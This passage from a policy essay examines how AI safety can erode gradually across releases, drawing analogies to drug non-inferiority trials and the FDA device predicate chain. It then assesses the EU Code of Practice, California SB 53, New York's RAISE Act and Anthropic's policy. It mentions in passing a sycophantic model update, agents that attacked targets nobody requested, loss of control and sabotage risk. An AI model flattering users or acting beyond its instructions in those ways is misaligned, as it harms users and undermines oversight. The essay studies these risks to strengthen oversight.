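| Their effects stay constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Their effects vary at random between trials | 13.3% | 3.1% |
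| Their effects decline steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Their effects decline, and researchers ignore the uncertainty in earlier estimates | 48% | 36% |

When drug effects stayed constant, biocreep was rare, and in several settings it never happened. Larger trials reduced the highest rate of ineffective approvals from 6.0% to 1.0%. They helped much less when effects declined, because the trials then relied on outdated evidence. Without a placebo group, researchers have to infer that the new drug works from the old drug's earlier success. If the old drug no longer works in the patients they now recruit, a useless new drug can look as good as the old one.

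The choice of comparator made little difference. Everson-Stewart and Emerson first compared new drugs with the approved drug that had the best estimated effect, and then with the one that would make it easiest for a useless drug to pass. The worst rate of ineffective approvals was 6.0% both times. But under both rules, researchers could choose from all the approved drugs. The simulations did not test always comparing with the newest version, which is the rule that matters most for AI releases.

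In most of the simulations, the quality of new drugs did not depend on the current standard drug. When new drugs tended to resemble the current standard, or to be slightly worse, biocreep could become much more common. In one setting, the share of series with an ineffective approval rose to 23%, even with the correct statistical method. This setup is closer to the AI case, because AI developers usually build a new model on what they learned from the last one, and the earlier model's faults may well carry over.

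### Evidence from real trials

Reviews of real trials have found conditions that could lead to biocreep, but little direct evidence that it has happened. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014), Gladstone and Vach collected the margins from 174 trials and estimated how likely a treatment that passed each trial was to be worse than its comparator. The median probability was 56% when they assumed that 69% of the treatments companies test are worse, and the average fell to 36% when they assumed that only half are. They thought the second assumption might be more realistic, because two earlier reviews had found that new treatments in such trials were, on average, about as good as the old ones.

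An average near zero suggests that gains and losses roughly cancel out across medicine, but one field could still be declining. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, identifies a risk of biocreep where companies test new stents and heart valves only against the previous generation. In another review, described in *Comparative Effectiveness Research*, Tsui and colleagues found that 101 of 162 non-inferiority trials used a comparator that nobody had proved effective. A chain of comparisons that starts with such a drug could be worthless from the beginning, even without biocreep.

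The constancy that Everson-Stewart and Emerson found so important also often seems to fail. *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews* (Duro, Julious and Ren, 2022) examined 236 meta-analyses covering 2,489 placebo-controlled trials. In 58.5% of the meta-analyses, the advantage over placebo tended to be smaller in later trials, though the average correlation was weak. Small early trials may have overestimated the benefit, which would explain part of the decline without the drugs getting worse. Even so, a margin based on those early results would be too generous.

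### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

Medical devices in the United States can reach the market through a similar chain of comparisons. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The predicate may have qualified by comparison with an earlier one. According to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, equivalence supports only the conclusion that the new device adds no new safety hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If the predicate was dangerous, the new device may be too.

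The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, in July 2008 without a clinical study. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its chain of predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades, back to three hips from before 1976. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) quotes their finding that manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

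The new implant had the same problem. Ardaugh and colleagues report that about 13% of patients needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in 2010.

This isn't clear evidence that small losses accumulated over 95 steps, since the earliest devices were already bad. The implant was also the first to combine three features that its predicates had only separately, including larger femoral heads and metal-on-metal joints. The failure may therefore have come from an interaction between these features, as OpenAI suspected of the changes in its April 2025 update. In either case, comparing the implant with conventional hips would have been more useful than checking how closely it resembled its predicates. The Australian joint registry made that comparison after the implant was on sale, and the high rate of repeat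 surgery became evident within nine months.

Long chains are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found that meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 had a median of 33 ancestors, over about seven generations. The last device in a chain can also have a very different use from the first. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test for identifying a tumour's origin, which was cleared through its similarity to software for diagnosing autoimmune disease. That software had relied for its own clearance on a screening kit for illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare samples with a database.

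### Whether a test could detect one step

If the developer in the ten-step series tests each model on a different set of 500 questions, and scores are near 50%, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 3.2 percentage points. A difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.2 points.

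The test flags a difference if two equally harmful models would produce one that large only 5% of the time. If the new model is one point worse, the test flags a difference about 6% of the time, and in almost a fifth of those cases the new model wrongly appears to be an improvement. If each of eleven models is one point worse than the last, the ten comparisons between neighbouring models will produce at least one flag a little under half the time. But they would produce at least one more than a third of the time even if all eleven models were equally harmful, so one flag is weak evidence that the models are getting worse.

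The total change is much easier to detect. The tenth successor is ten points worse than the first model, and the test flags this gap about 89% of the time.

The developer can improve its chances of detecting the step by giving both models the same questions, because a question that is unusually likely to draw out encouragement then affects both scores. How much this helps depends on how often the models behave differently on the same question. Suppose they differ on 10% of questions, with the new model worse on 5.5% and better on 4.5%, so that it is one point worse overall. The standard error falls to about 1.4 points, but the test still flags the step only 11% of the time. The second-to-last row of the table assumes that the first and last models differ on 30% of questions.

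| Comparison, with 500 questions per model | True change | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring models, different questions | 1 point | 6% |
| Neighbouring models, same questions | 1 point | 11% |
| First model and fifth successor, different questions | 5 points | 35% |
| First model and tenth successor, different questions | 10 points | 89% |
| First model and tenth successor, same questions | 10 points | 99% |
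| Straight line through all eleven scores, different questions | 1 point per release | Over 99% |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a single step, the developer would need about 39,000 separate questions for each model, or about 7,800 if both models answered the same ones. To detect the change across the whole series, it needs only 500 per model and a record of the earlier scores, but it learns about the trend late. Comparing the fifth successor with the first model gives only a 35% chance of a flag, although 2,000 questions per model would raise that to about 89%.

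The developer could also reverse the burden of proof, as in a drug trial, and release a model only if it can show that the model is no more than two points worse than the last. With 500 separate questions per model, even an equally good successor would pass only about 9% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 9,800 questions per model. A strict rule with a small test would therefore block nearly every release, and a developer under commercial pressure would probably respond by widening the margin. A larger test would be better, but if the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, the score could still fall by up to 20 points over ten releases that all pass.

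### Which earlier model to compare with

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a company that keeps updating a diagnostic program. They measured the program's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it correctly identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Each update had to be better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

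In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the company alternated which measure got worse. The company could claim an improvement with every update, yet each pair of updates left both measures 1.25 points worse. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds, then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the average sensitivity of the program in use at the end. Specificity followed almost the same pattern.

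| Rule for approving updates | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each proposal with the latest version allowed biocreep. The rule that used the first version instead prevented biocreep but let the company lose about half of its later gains. Only the rule that compared each proposal with every approved version did well in both simulations.

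A fixed reference therefore works best as a minimum standard. If a developer reduces harmful encouragement from 50% to 40%, a rule that allows a two-point rise from the first model would let the rate return to 52%, while a rule based on the best earlier model would cap it at 42%. The developer can also treat the two points as an allowance for the whole series. If one release raises the rate by one point, later releases can add only one more point in total, unless one of them lowers the rate.

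The best earlier score is likely to be partly luck. If ten earlier models all had a true harm rate of 50%, the best of them would still score about 46.5% on average in a test of 500 separate questions. A new model with the same true rate would then look about 3.5 points worse. The developer can avoid this by retesting the apparent best model alongside the new one on fresh questions.

Feng and colleagues also capped the expected number of bad updates their rule would approve by chance over fifteen rounds, and each new test used up part of that allowance. They found that no such rule can work indefinitely without holding back too many good updates, and suggested a full expert review every couple of years. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), adds that these protections can fail if the patient data change over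 time.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug trial usually has one main outcome, such as survival, whereas a chatbot can become more flattering and worse at refusing to help hackers while getting better at medicine. If a developer tests twenty unrelated behaviours at the 5% level, there is about a 64% chance that at least one test will flag a model that has not changed. Making each test stricter reduces these false alarms but also makes gradual decline harder to detect. A developer will also miss changes in a behaviour it doesn't measure, whatever it compares the new model with, as OpenAI found with sycophancy.

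Drug researchers can also use a placebo to define "no effect". For biological weapons, an AI developer can use a rough equivalent, the group that has only a search engine. For flattery, the right comparison is less obvious, because people without a chatbot might ask a friend, who may flatter them too. Comparing every model with the first one shows how far later models have moved from it, but not whether the first one was acceptable.

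AI tests also become less reliable with use, unlike survival as a measure in drug trials. Questions can leak into training data, or developers can adjust a model until it does well on them, so the score improves more than the behaviour does. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority trials, explains why an insensitive test is especially dangerous in such trials. A trial that could not detect a real difference may find none, and so count as evidence that the new drug is good enough. Similarly, every model may pass a benchmark that has become unreliable.

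The developer can replace the questions, but it then needs a way to compare new scores with old ones. That comparison is easier for AI than for drugs. Drug researchers can't ethically return to giving patients a placebo, so they have to rely on trials that may be decades old. A developer that has kept its first model can run it and the newest one on the new questions without putting any user at risk.

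## What EU and US rules take as the thing to be assessed

Lawmakers who regulate AI first have to decide what developers should assess. It could be each release, a model with all its later updates, or only the kind of event in which a model hurts many people at once. This choice partly determines whether anyone has a duty to look for accumulative harm.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced models, those "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out detailed measures that these developers can follow to show that they comply. The European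 Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the Act. In the United States, the closest equivalents are two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Rule | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 |
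| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; developers may show in other ways that they comply |
| European Commission guidelines | Not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, but not in force until 1 January 2027 |

### One model or eleven?

The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that builds its general abilities. Anything the same developer does to the model later, before or after release, produces another version of the same model. So if the developer in the ten-step series made all ten changes by further training the first model, the Commission counts the original and its ten successors as one model, but if it started each time with a new pre-training run, the Commission counts eleven.

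The first case is easier to regulate. The developer must keep assessing the model throughout its life, and the Code requires it to consider together all the versions that contribute to the risk. It must also define measurable levels of risk in advance and leave a safety margin. If it sets the limit at 55%, the sixth successor exceeds it at 56%, even though the fifth was only one point lower. This approach is weak because developers choose these levels themselves and can revise them.

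If the releases are separate models, the developer has to assess each one, but comparing a new model with an earlier one can sometimes reduce the work.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer compares the two models one risk at a time, so a new model might qualify for lighter treatment on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

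If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't have to have independent outsiders evaluate it before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also doesn't have to send an updated report every six months to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The developer must still test the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

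To show similarity, the developer must first look for new ways the model could cause the harm and find none that differ materially from the reference model's. It then runs quick benchmarks, and the new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. It may disregard "minor increases" in capability if they don't materially increase the risk, but it must allow a wide enough safety margin for errors in its tests and gaps in its knowledge.

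The reference model must either have passed the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out. In the second case, it may never have had a thorough assessment, so a chain of comparisons could start from a weak model, much like the drug trials whose comparator nobody had proved effective. The Code offers some protection by ruling out any reference model whose risks the developer has reasonable grounds to think are unacceptable.

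Under the Code, a developer can use a competitor's model as the reference only if it has everything it needs to assess that model fully, including the trained parameters. This is much stricter than the competitor clauses in developers' own frameworks. The Code is more lenient about protecting models from theft, since a developer need not follow its security measures for a model less capable than at least one open-weight model. This exemption resembles Google DeepMind's clause.

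### Whether the comparisons can form a chain

Suppose model A has passed the full assessment and model B qualifies as similarly safe by comparison with A. If C could then qualify by comparison with B, and D by comparison with C, the Code would allow something like biocreep, because nobody would have to add up the minor increases in risk.

Appendix 2.1 of the Code probably prevents this. Under its point (1)(b), a reference model released after the Code must have completed the full assessment. If a model loses its similarly safe status, the last paragraph of Appendix 2.2 requires the developer to complete, among other things, the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. The drafters evidently thought that a model with this status had not completed the full assessment. B therefore can't be a reference for C, and the developer must compare C with A.

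A developer might reply that the exemption from outside evaluation is one of the assessment's rules, and that B has met every requirement those rules set for a model of its kind. The Code doesn't expressly rule out this reading. But its measures are to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and that favours the stricter reading.

Suppose that the eleven models in the ten-step series are separate, that the harmful tendency counts as a systemic risk, and that a rise of up to two points counts as minor. On the lenient reading, all ten successors could qualify through their predecessors and be released without outside evaluation. On the stricter reading, every model must be compared with the first, so the third successor, at 53%, does not qualify and can be released only after outsiders have tested it.

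Once the third successor has passed that full assessment, it can become a reference for later models, so the baseline can rise a few points at a time even on the stricter reading. The developer's own limit on acceptable risk caps the total rise, and it applies to every model, whether or not the model is similarly safe. The outside evaluations make it harder for the developer to reach that limit without anyone else noticing.

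The Code also lets the developer choose among several qualifying reference models. After making its models safer, it can still compare the next one with an older, less safe one, as long as it has no reason to think the older model's risks are unacceptable. Feng and colleagues' rule, which compared each update with every approved version, would not allow this.

If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because of a newly discovered serious fault, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the missing parts of the assessment. When all the later models rely directly on A, this deadline applies to all of them at once. If each model relied on the one before it instead, it would be unclear whether a fault in A also disqualified D.

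### Whether slow harm can be a systemic risk

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The Code calls these features essential and lists six more that only help make a risk systemic. Some of those six fit accumulative harm better than others.

| Contributing feature | Meaning in the Code | Fit with slow accumulation |
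|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | Grows with the model's abilities | Depends on the harm |
| Reach-dependent | Grows with the number of people the model reaches | Good |
| High velocity | Can happen faster than people can respond | Poor |
| Compounding or cascading | Can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | Good only if one harm sets off another |
| Hard or impossible to reverse | Causes lasting changes that take great effort to repair | Often good |
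| Asymmetric impact | A few actors or events cause disproportionate harm | Usually poor |

Slow accumulation can count, since speed is not essential. "Compounding" refers only to one risk triggering another. It covers Kasirzadeh's accumulative path to catastrophe, in which separate disruptions together weaken a society, but not ten releases that each add a little to the same harm.

Several of the Code's examples could also develop gradually. Developers must consider risks to public mental health and democratic processes when listing possible systemic risks. They must always assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. Its description mentions people who "cannot reasonably detect such influence", so an effect can count as harmful even if its victims don't notice it. But the description also requires a "strategic" distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which may not cover a chatbot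 that became flattering because users liked flattery.

A bigger obstacle to counting flattery as a systemic risk is that such a risk must be specific to the most advanced abilities. Fairly simple models can flatter people, so a developer could argue that a slow loss of users' judgement is a real harm but not a systemic risk. However, a more capable model might be much better at winning trust.

The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change as models improve. The 10²⁵ presumption stays in place unless the Commission changes it, but a developer above that threshold can try to show that its model has fallen behind the leaders. If the Commission agrees, the developer no longer has to assess systemic risk, even if the model is just as dangerous as before. The Code's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's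 *AI Act Documents*. The duties would mostly not cover harm that builds up through dozens of less advanced models.

Even for the leading companies, the risk to be assessed is still the risk "stemming from the model". The Code requires a developer to consider a model's different risks together and judge whether its overall systemic risk is acceptable, but it does not require the developer to add up the risk from all its models, or from all developers. However, under one recital, signatories are asked to extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks, so a developer that saw a steady rise would find it hard to claim that its trend was irrelevant.

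### Small modifications and the compute threshold

The Commission counts training compute cumulatively for the developer that made the model. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model and 3 × 10²³ more on each update. The fourth update brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, above the threshold at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must track the total throughout the model's life and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold.

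Companies often modify models they did not make, for example by training them further on medical records. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The one-third test never applies to the original provider, as the law firm Orrick notes in its summary, *EU Commission* (2025).

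The guidelines' section on modifiers has no rule for adding up repeated changes. Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and another company modifies it five times, using 3 × 10²⁴ operations each time. Each change uses a tenth of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold, but together they use half. The Commission could still treat the five changes as one, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the test is whether the model has changed significantly. But a company that wanted to avoid the duties would have a reason to split its work into smaller changes.

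The changes are harder to add up if five different companies make them in turn, each using no more than a tenth of the original compute. If each company treats the model it received as the original, the allowance grows slightly at every step. After the first change, for example, it rises from a third of 3 × 10²⁵ to a third of 3.3 × 10²⁵.

Compute is also a poor guide to some kinds of harm. The Commission chose a relative threshold because teaching a large model a given amount of new material takes more compute than teaching a small one. But a company may need little new material to make a model more flattering or remove its safeguards. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and expects more to do so as companies use more compute for them.

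### A single incident in California and New York

The two American laws require developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", to report on their assessments when they release a model, and to notify the state of serious incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act in an AI policy database, defines a risk as catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and the model would "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people" or to property losses of "more than one billion dollars". All the harm must come from "a single incident".

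That incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and figures. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York's governor had threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, and that the compromise copied much of that text.

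Both definitions therefore exclude harm that accumulates over many separate incidents. Suppose, as before, that each release in the ten-step series leads the model to encourage 10,000 more people a year. If one in a hundred of them were seriously injured, each step would cause 100 serious injuries a year. That is twice the threshold, but the injuries would come from 100 incidents with one victim each. By contrast, a single chemical attack that killed 51 people would qualify if the model had given expert-level help with it.

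The rule would cover the ten-step series only if the words "single incident" were removed and the list of three kinds of conduct were also expanded, because the list does not include encouraging users in harmful plans.

The definition allows for several contributors to one incident. If three developers' models each gave important help with an attack, each could have contributed materially, even if the attackers would have succeeded with any two of them. The law can therefore cover cases like Parfit's two gunmen. It probably doesn't cover a developer whose contribution to an attack was imperceptible, since that is unlikely to count as material.

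Neither act defines "incident", so a court might treat a month of linked attacks on hospitals as a single incident. But the drafting history of the California act suggests a narrow reading. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version that covered harm to at least 100 people from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The legislature later halved that threshold and removed "scheme, or course of conduct".

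These laws exclude the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model", the acts' term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. Other models' answers therefore don't directly shift the baseline against which a new model's risk is assessed. A developer can't excuse its model's advice on weapons by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice, though it perhaps could once somebody had posted the rival's answer on a website.

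Both states also count the compute used for later modifications, along with that used for the original training, when they decide whether a model is large enough to be covered. They require a new report for any "substantially modified" version, but leave each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. Neither act requires the developer to add up changes that were too small to report separately.

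### Reasons for narrow limits

The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the one-third threshold because it lets companies know in advance whether the law applies to them, and because the great majority can then build on existing models without excessive regulation. California's legislature had similar concerns when it asked the state's technology department to review the definition of a frontier model every year and to favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify. A test of whether a model had contributed to a gradual loss of public judgement would meet none of these criteria.

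An incident is also easier to investigate because it has a date, identifiable victims and a chain of events, all of which belong in an incident report under the EU Code. An accumulative harm may have thousands of partial causes. New York's act preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible, and developers could nearly always make that argument about an accumulative harm.

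Without some lower limit on the size of the changes that must be evaluated, the duties might never end. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. A developer that updated its chatbot every week and evaluated each update for that long would always have four evaluations running, most of them on changes too small to detect. The developer would probably either stop making useful improvements or turn the evaluations into a formality.

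### What the limits leave out

These are good reasons not to blame or fine a developer for every small step, but weaker reasons not to make it measure their combined effect. The American laws mainly require developers to assess risks and disclose what they find, which doesn't depend on proving who caused a harm. Even where causation matters, some courts hold contributors liable without proof that each one's contribution was necessary for the harm.

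Legislators can also write clear rules about totals. All three jurisdictions already add up compute over a model's life, and a law could also limit the number of serious injuries linked to a developer's models in a year, counted by a stated method. Linking injuries to a model would be hard, but investigators face that problem in single incidents too. A yearly count would also avoid having to assess every weekly update separately.

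The EU's reporting rules partly address this. Under the Code, a developer must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to somebody's mental or physical health within 15 days. The report must include any related patterns the developer has found in its monitoring. One report is little evidence of a trend, but the AI Office could compare several years of them. California's yearly incident report will cover only "critical safety incidents". New York's must cover them too, but the office that writes it can add any other information it considers relevant to model safety. In both states, a death counts as a critical safety incident if it follows from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, for example, but not simply because a chatbot encouraged a user's plan.

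A narrow definition also affects what developers look for. A company can comply with SB 53 without testing for sycophancy, because the framework it must publish concerns only catastrophic risk. Other laws only partly fill this gap. New York's act leaves existing duties and remedies in place, and people have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o without needing to show a catastrophe. But such lawsuits usually come after somebody has been hurt, and each concerns particular victims, so they are a slow way to discover a trend across many releases.

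California's yearly review is unlikely to close the gap either. It covers which models and developers the act should apply to, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The office that administers New York's act can recommend changes to any part of it, starting with its first annual report in 2028.

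## Rules for the whole series: re-testing triggers, periodic reports and limits on pace

California and New York don't require developers to add up changes that were each too small to report, but some developers have adopted their own rules that count many steps together. The oldest of these rules triggers a new assessment once enough small changes have accumulated.

### Counting changes until they trigger a test

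Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both gives a ninefold gain. In October 2024, according to the changelog in its current policy, Anthropic set the interval for full assessments at a fourfold gain or six months of "accumulated post-training enhancements", meaning improvements made after the main training run. The second condition is more useful for the ten-step series, because a developer can make a chatbot more flattering with very little compute.

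How well a fourfold trigger works depends on where the count starts. Suppose a developer makes five changes, each of which multiplies effective compute by 1.4.

| Change | Growth since the previous model | Growth since the last full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Second | 1.4 times | 1.96 times |
| Third | 1.4 times | 2.74 times |
| Fourth | 1.4 times | 3.84 times |
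| Fifth | 1.4 times | 5.38 times |

If the developer counts from the previous model, it never has to run a full assessment, however many changes it makes. The fifth change does trigger one if the developer counts from the last model it fully assessed. Splitting the work into smaller steps then only delays the assessment. With changes of 1.1 times each, the fifteenth takes the total past four times. Anthropic described its rule as a "cadence" for comprehensive assessments, which suggests that it counted from the last assessment. The developer also has to make sure that a quick check doesn't restart the count, or it will again be comparing each model only with the one before.

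The trigger only determines when the developer re-tests. After the fifth change, the count resets to one, and a model with more than five times the effective compute becomes the new starting point. Because the starting point moves, only a fixed capability threshold can stop the series.

Anthropic's first policy also had a safety margin to cover growth between assessments. Its tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold gain. A developer that made the five changes above would have set off the trigger at a 5.38-fold gain, still within this margin. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. In 2024 it replaced the figure with informal estimates of how much further progress would improve the model.

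According to the same page, Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six because it had finished one round of tests three days late and decided that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. Poor tests every three months may well be worse than good ones every six. Comparing models six months apart also makes a gradual rise easier to detect, but this is not a reason to test less often, because a developer that keeps its old results can test every three months and still make that comparison. Suppose the developer in the ten-step series makes one release a month and uses 500 separate questions for each model it tests. A comparison across three months has about a 16% chance of flagging the three-point rise, while one across six months has a little under a 50% chance of flagging the six-point rise.

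OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for new evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Both companies had dropped these figures by the end of 2025. Anthropic's fourfold trigger now appears only in the history at the back of its policy.

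Anthropic now publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The earlier analysis can be in a system card, so if every release has a system card that covers these risks, the point of comparison moves up each time, and five modest improvements might never trigger the extra analysis. Anthropic has also used a fixed point of comparison. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, so it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. A developer that can't tell when it has crossed a threshold can at least agree beforehand to do the extra work from a certain model onwards.

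### Reports on all the models in use

Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied mainly on scheduled reports. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, even if it has released nothing. Each report covers all its publicly available models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. The first came out in February 2026 and another in August.

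The policy requires these reports to state absolute risk, so comparing the newest model with its predecessor would not be enough. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards, then assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic defends a decision partly on the grounds that its model adds little to that risk, and the industry's total risk is high, it must describe how its rivals' models and safeguards compare with its own. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

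A report like this could reveal changes that comparisons between consecutive releases miss. With monthly releases and a report every six months, the developer in the ten-step series would report a rate of 50% and then one of 56%. Readers would see the rise even if nobody had noticed any single step. But this works only if both reports use the same measure, which Anthropic's policy doesn't require. Anthropic must list changes to its safeguards since the last report, but there is no similar rule for changes in a model's behaviour. The policy also calls for an overall assessment of risk, without requiring a numerical estimate or setting a numerical limit on the total.

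The reports cover only catastrophic risks, so Anthropic could leave out a slow rise in flattery. Its definition of catastrophic risk is still broader than those in the American state laws, because it includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" and doesn't require a single incident. It would therefore cover the accumulative path to catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes.

Anthropic writes the reports itself, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve them. Outside review is required if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request an outside review. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds the reports AI companies have published so far very informative, and often embarrassing for the companies. But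 he doubts that a law could specify such a report so that an unwilling company would find it hard to game.

### Limits on how fast models may change

Regular reports can show that risk is rising without giving anyone time to respond. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing progress across the industry. It launched with 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

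Anthropic's chief executive went further that September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress", and that governments then try to coordinate globally.

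Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His case therefore depends on what companies do with the time, since a developer that waits two months between releases without testing anything only delays the harm.

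In November he proposed legislation that included a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each model had to wait before helping to build the next, a 14-day rule would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day rule six and a 90-day rule four. These rules limit how many generations a company can build in a year, but not how much each one improves on the last. They also don't apply to the ten-step series, where people make the changes and the problem is what the chatbot tells its users.

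Anthropic's policy contains a different measure of pace. One way for the company to cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research is to make as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two, for reasons that plausibly include automation. It must compare this with the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. If every change multiplies effective compute by 1.4, changes come about every eight weeks at the normal pace and every four at double speed. Each change is the same size in both cases, so a test of one model against the last could not detect the acceleration.

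A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker reports that he called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. The delay may still have made Anthropic's model safer, but it probably did little to slow the industry.

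Others object to the proposals themselves. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks Amodei has not explained who would oversee the regulators, and worries that the leading companies would end up writing the rules to keep competitors out.

### The case for releasing early and often

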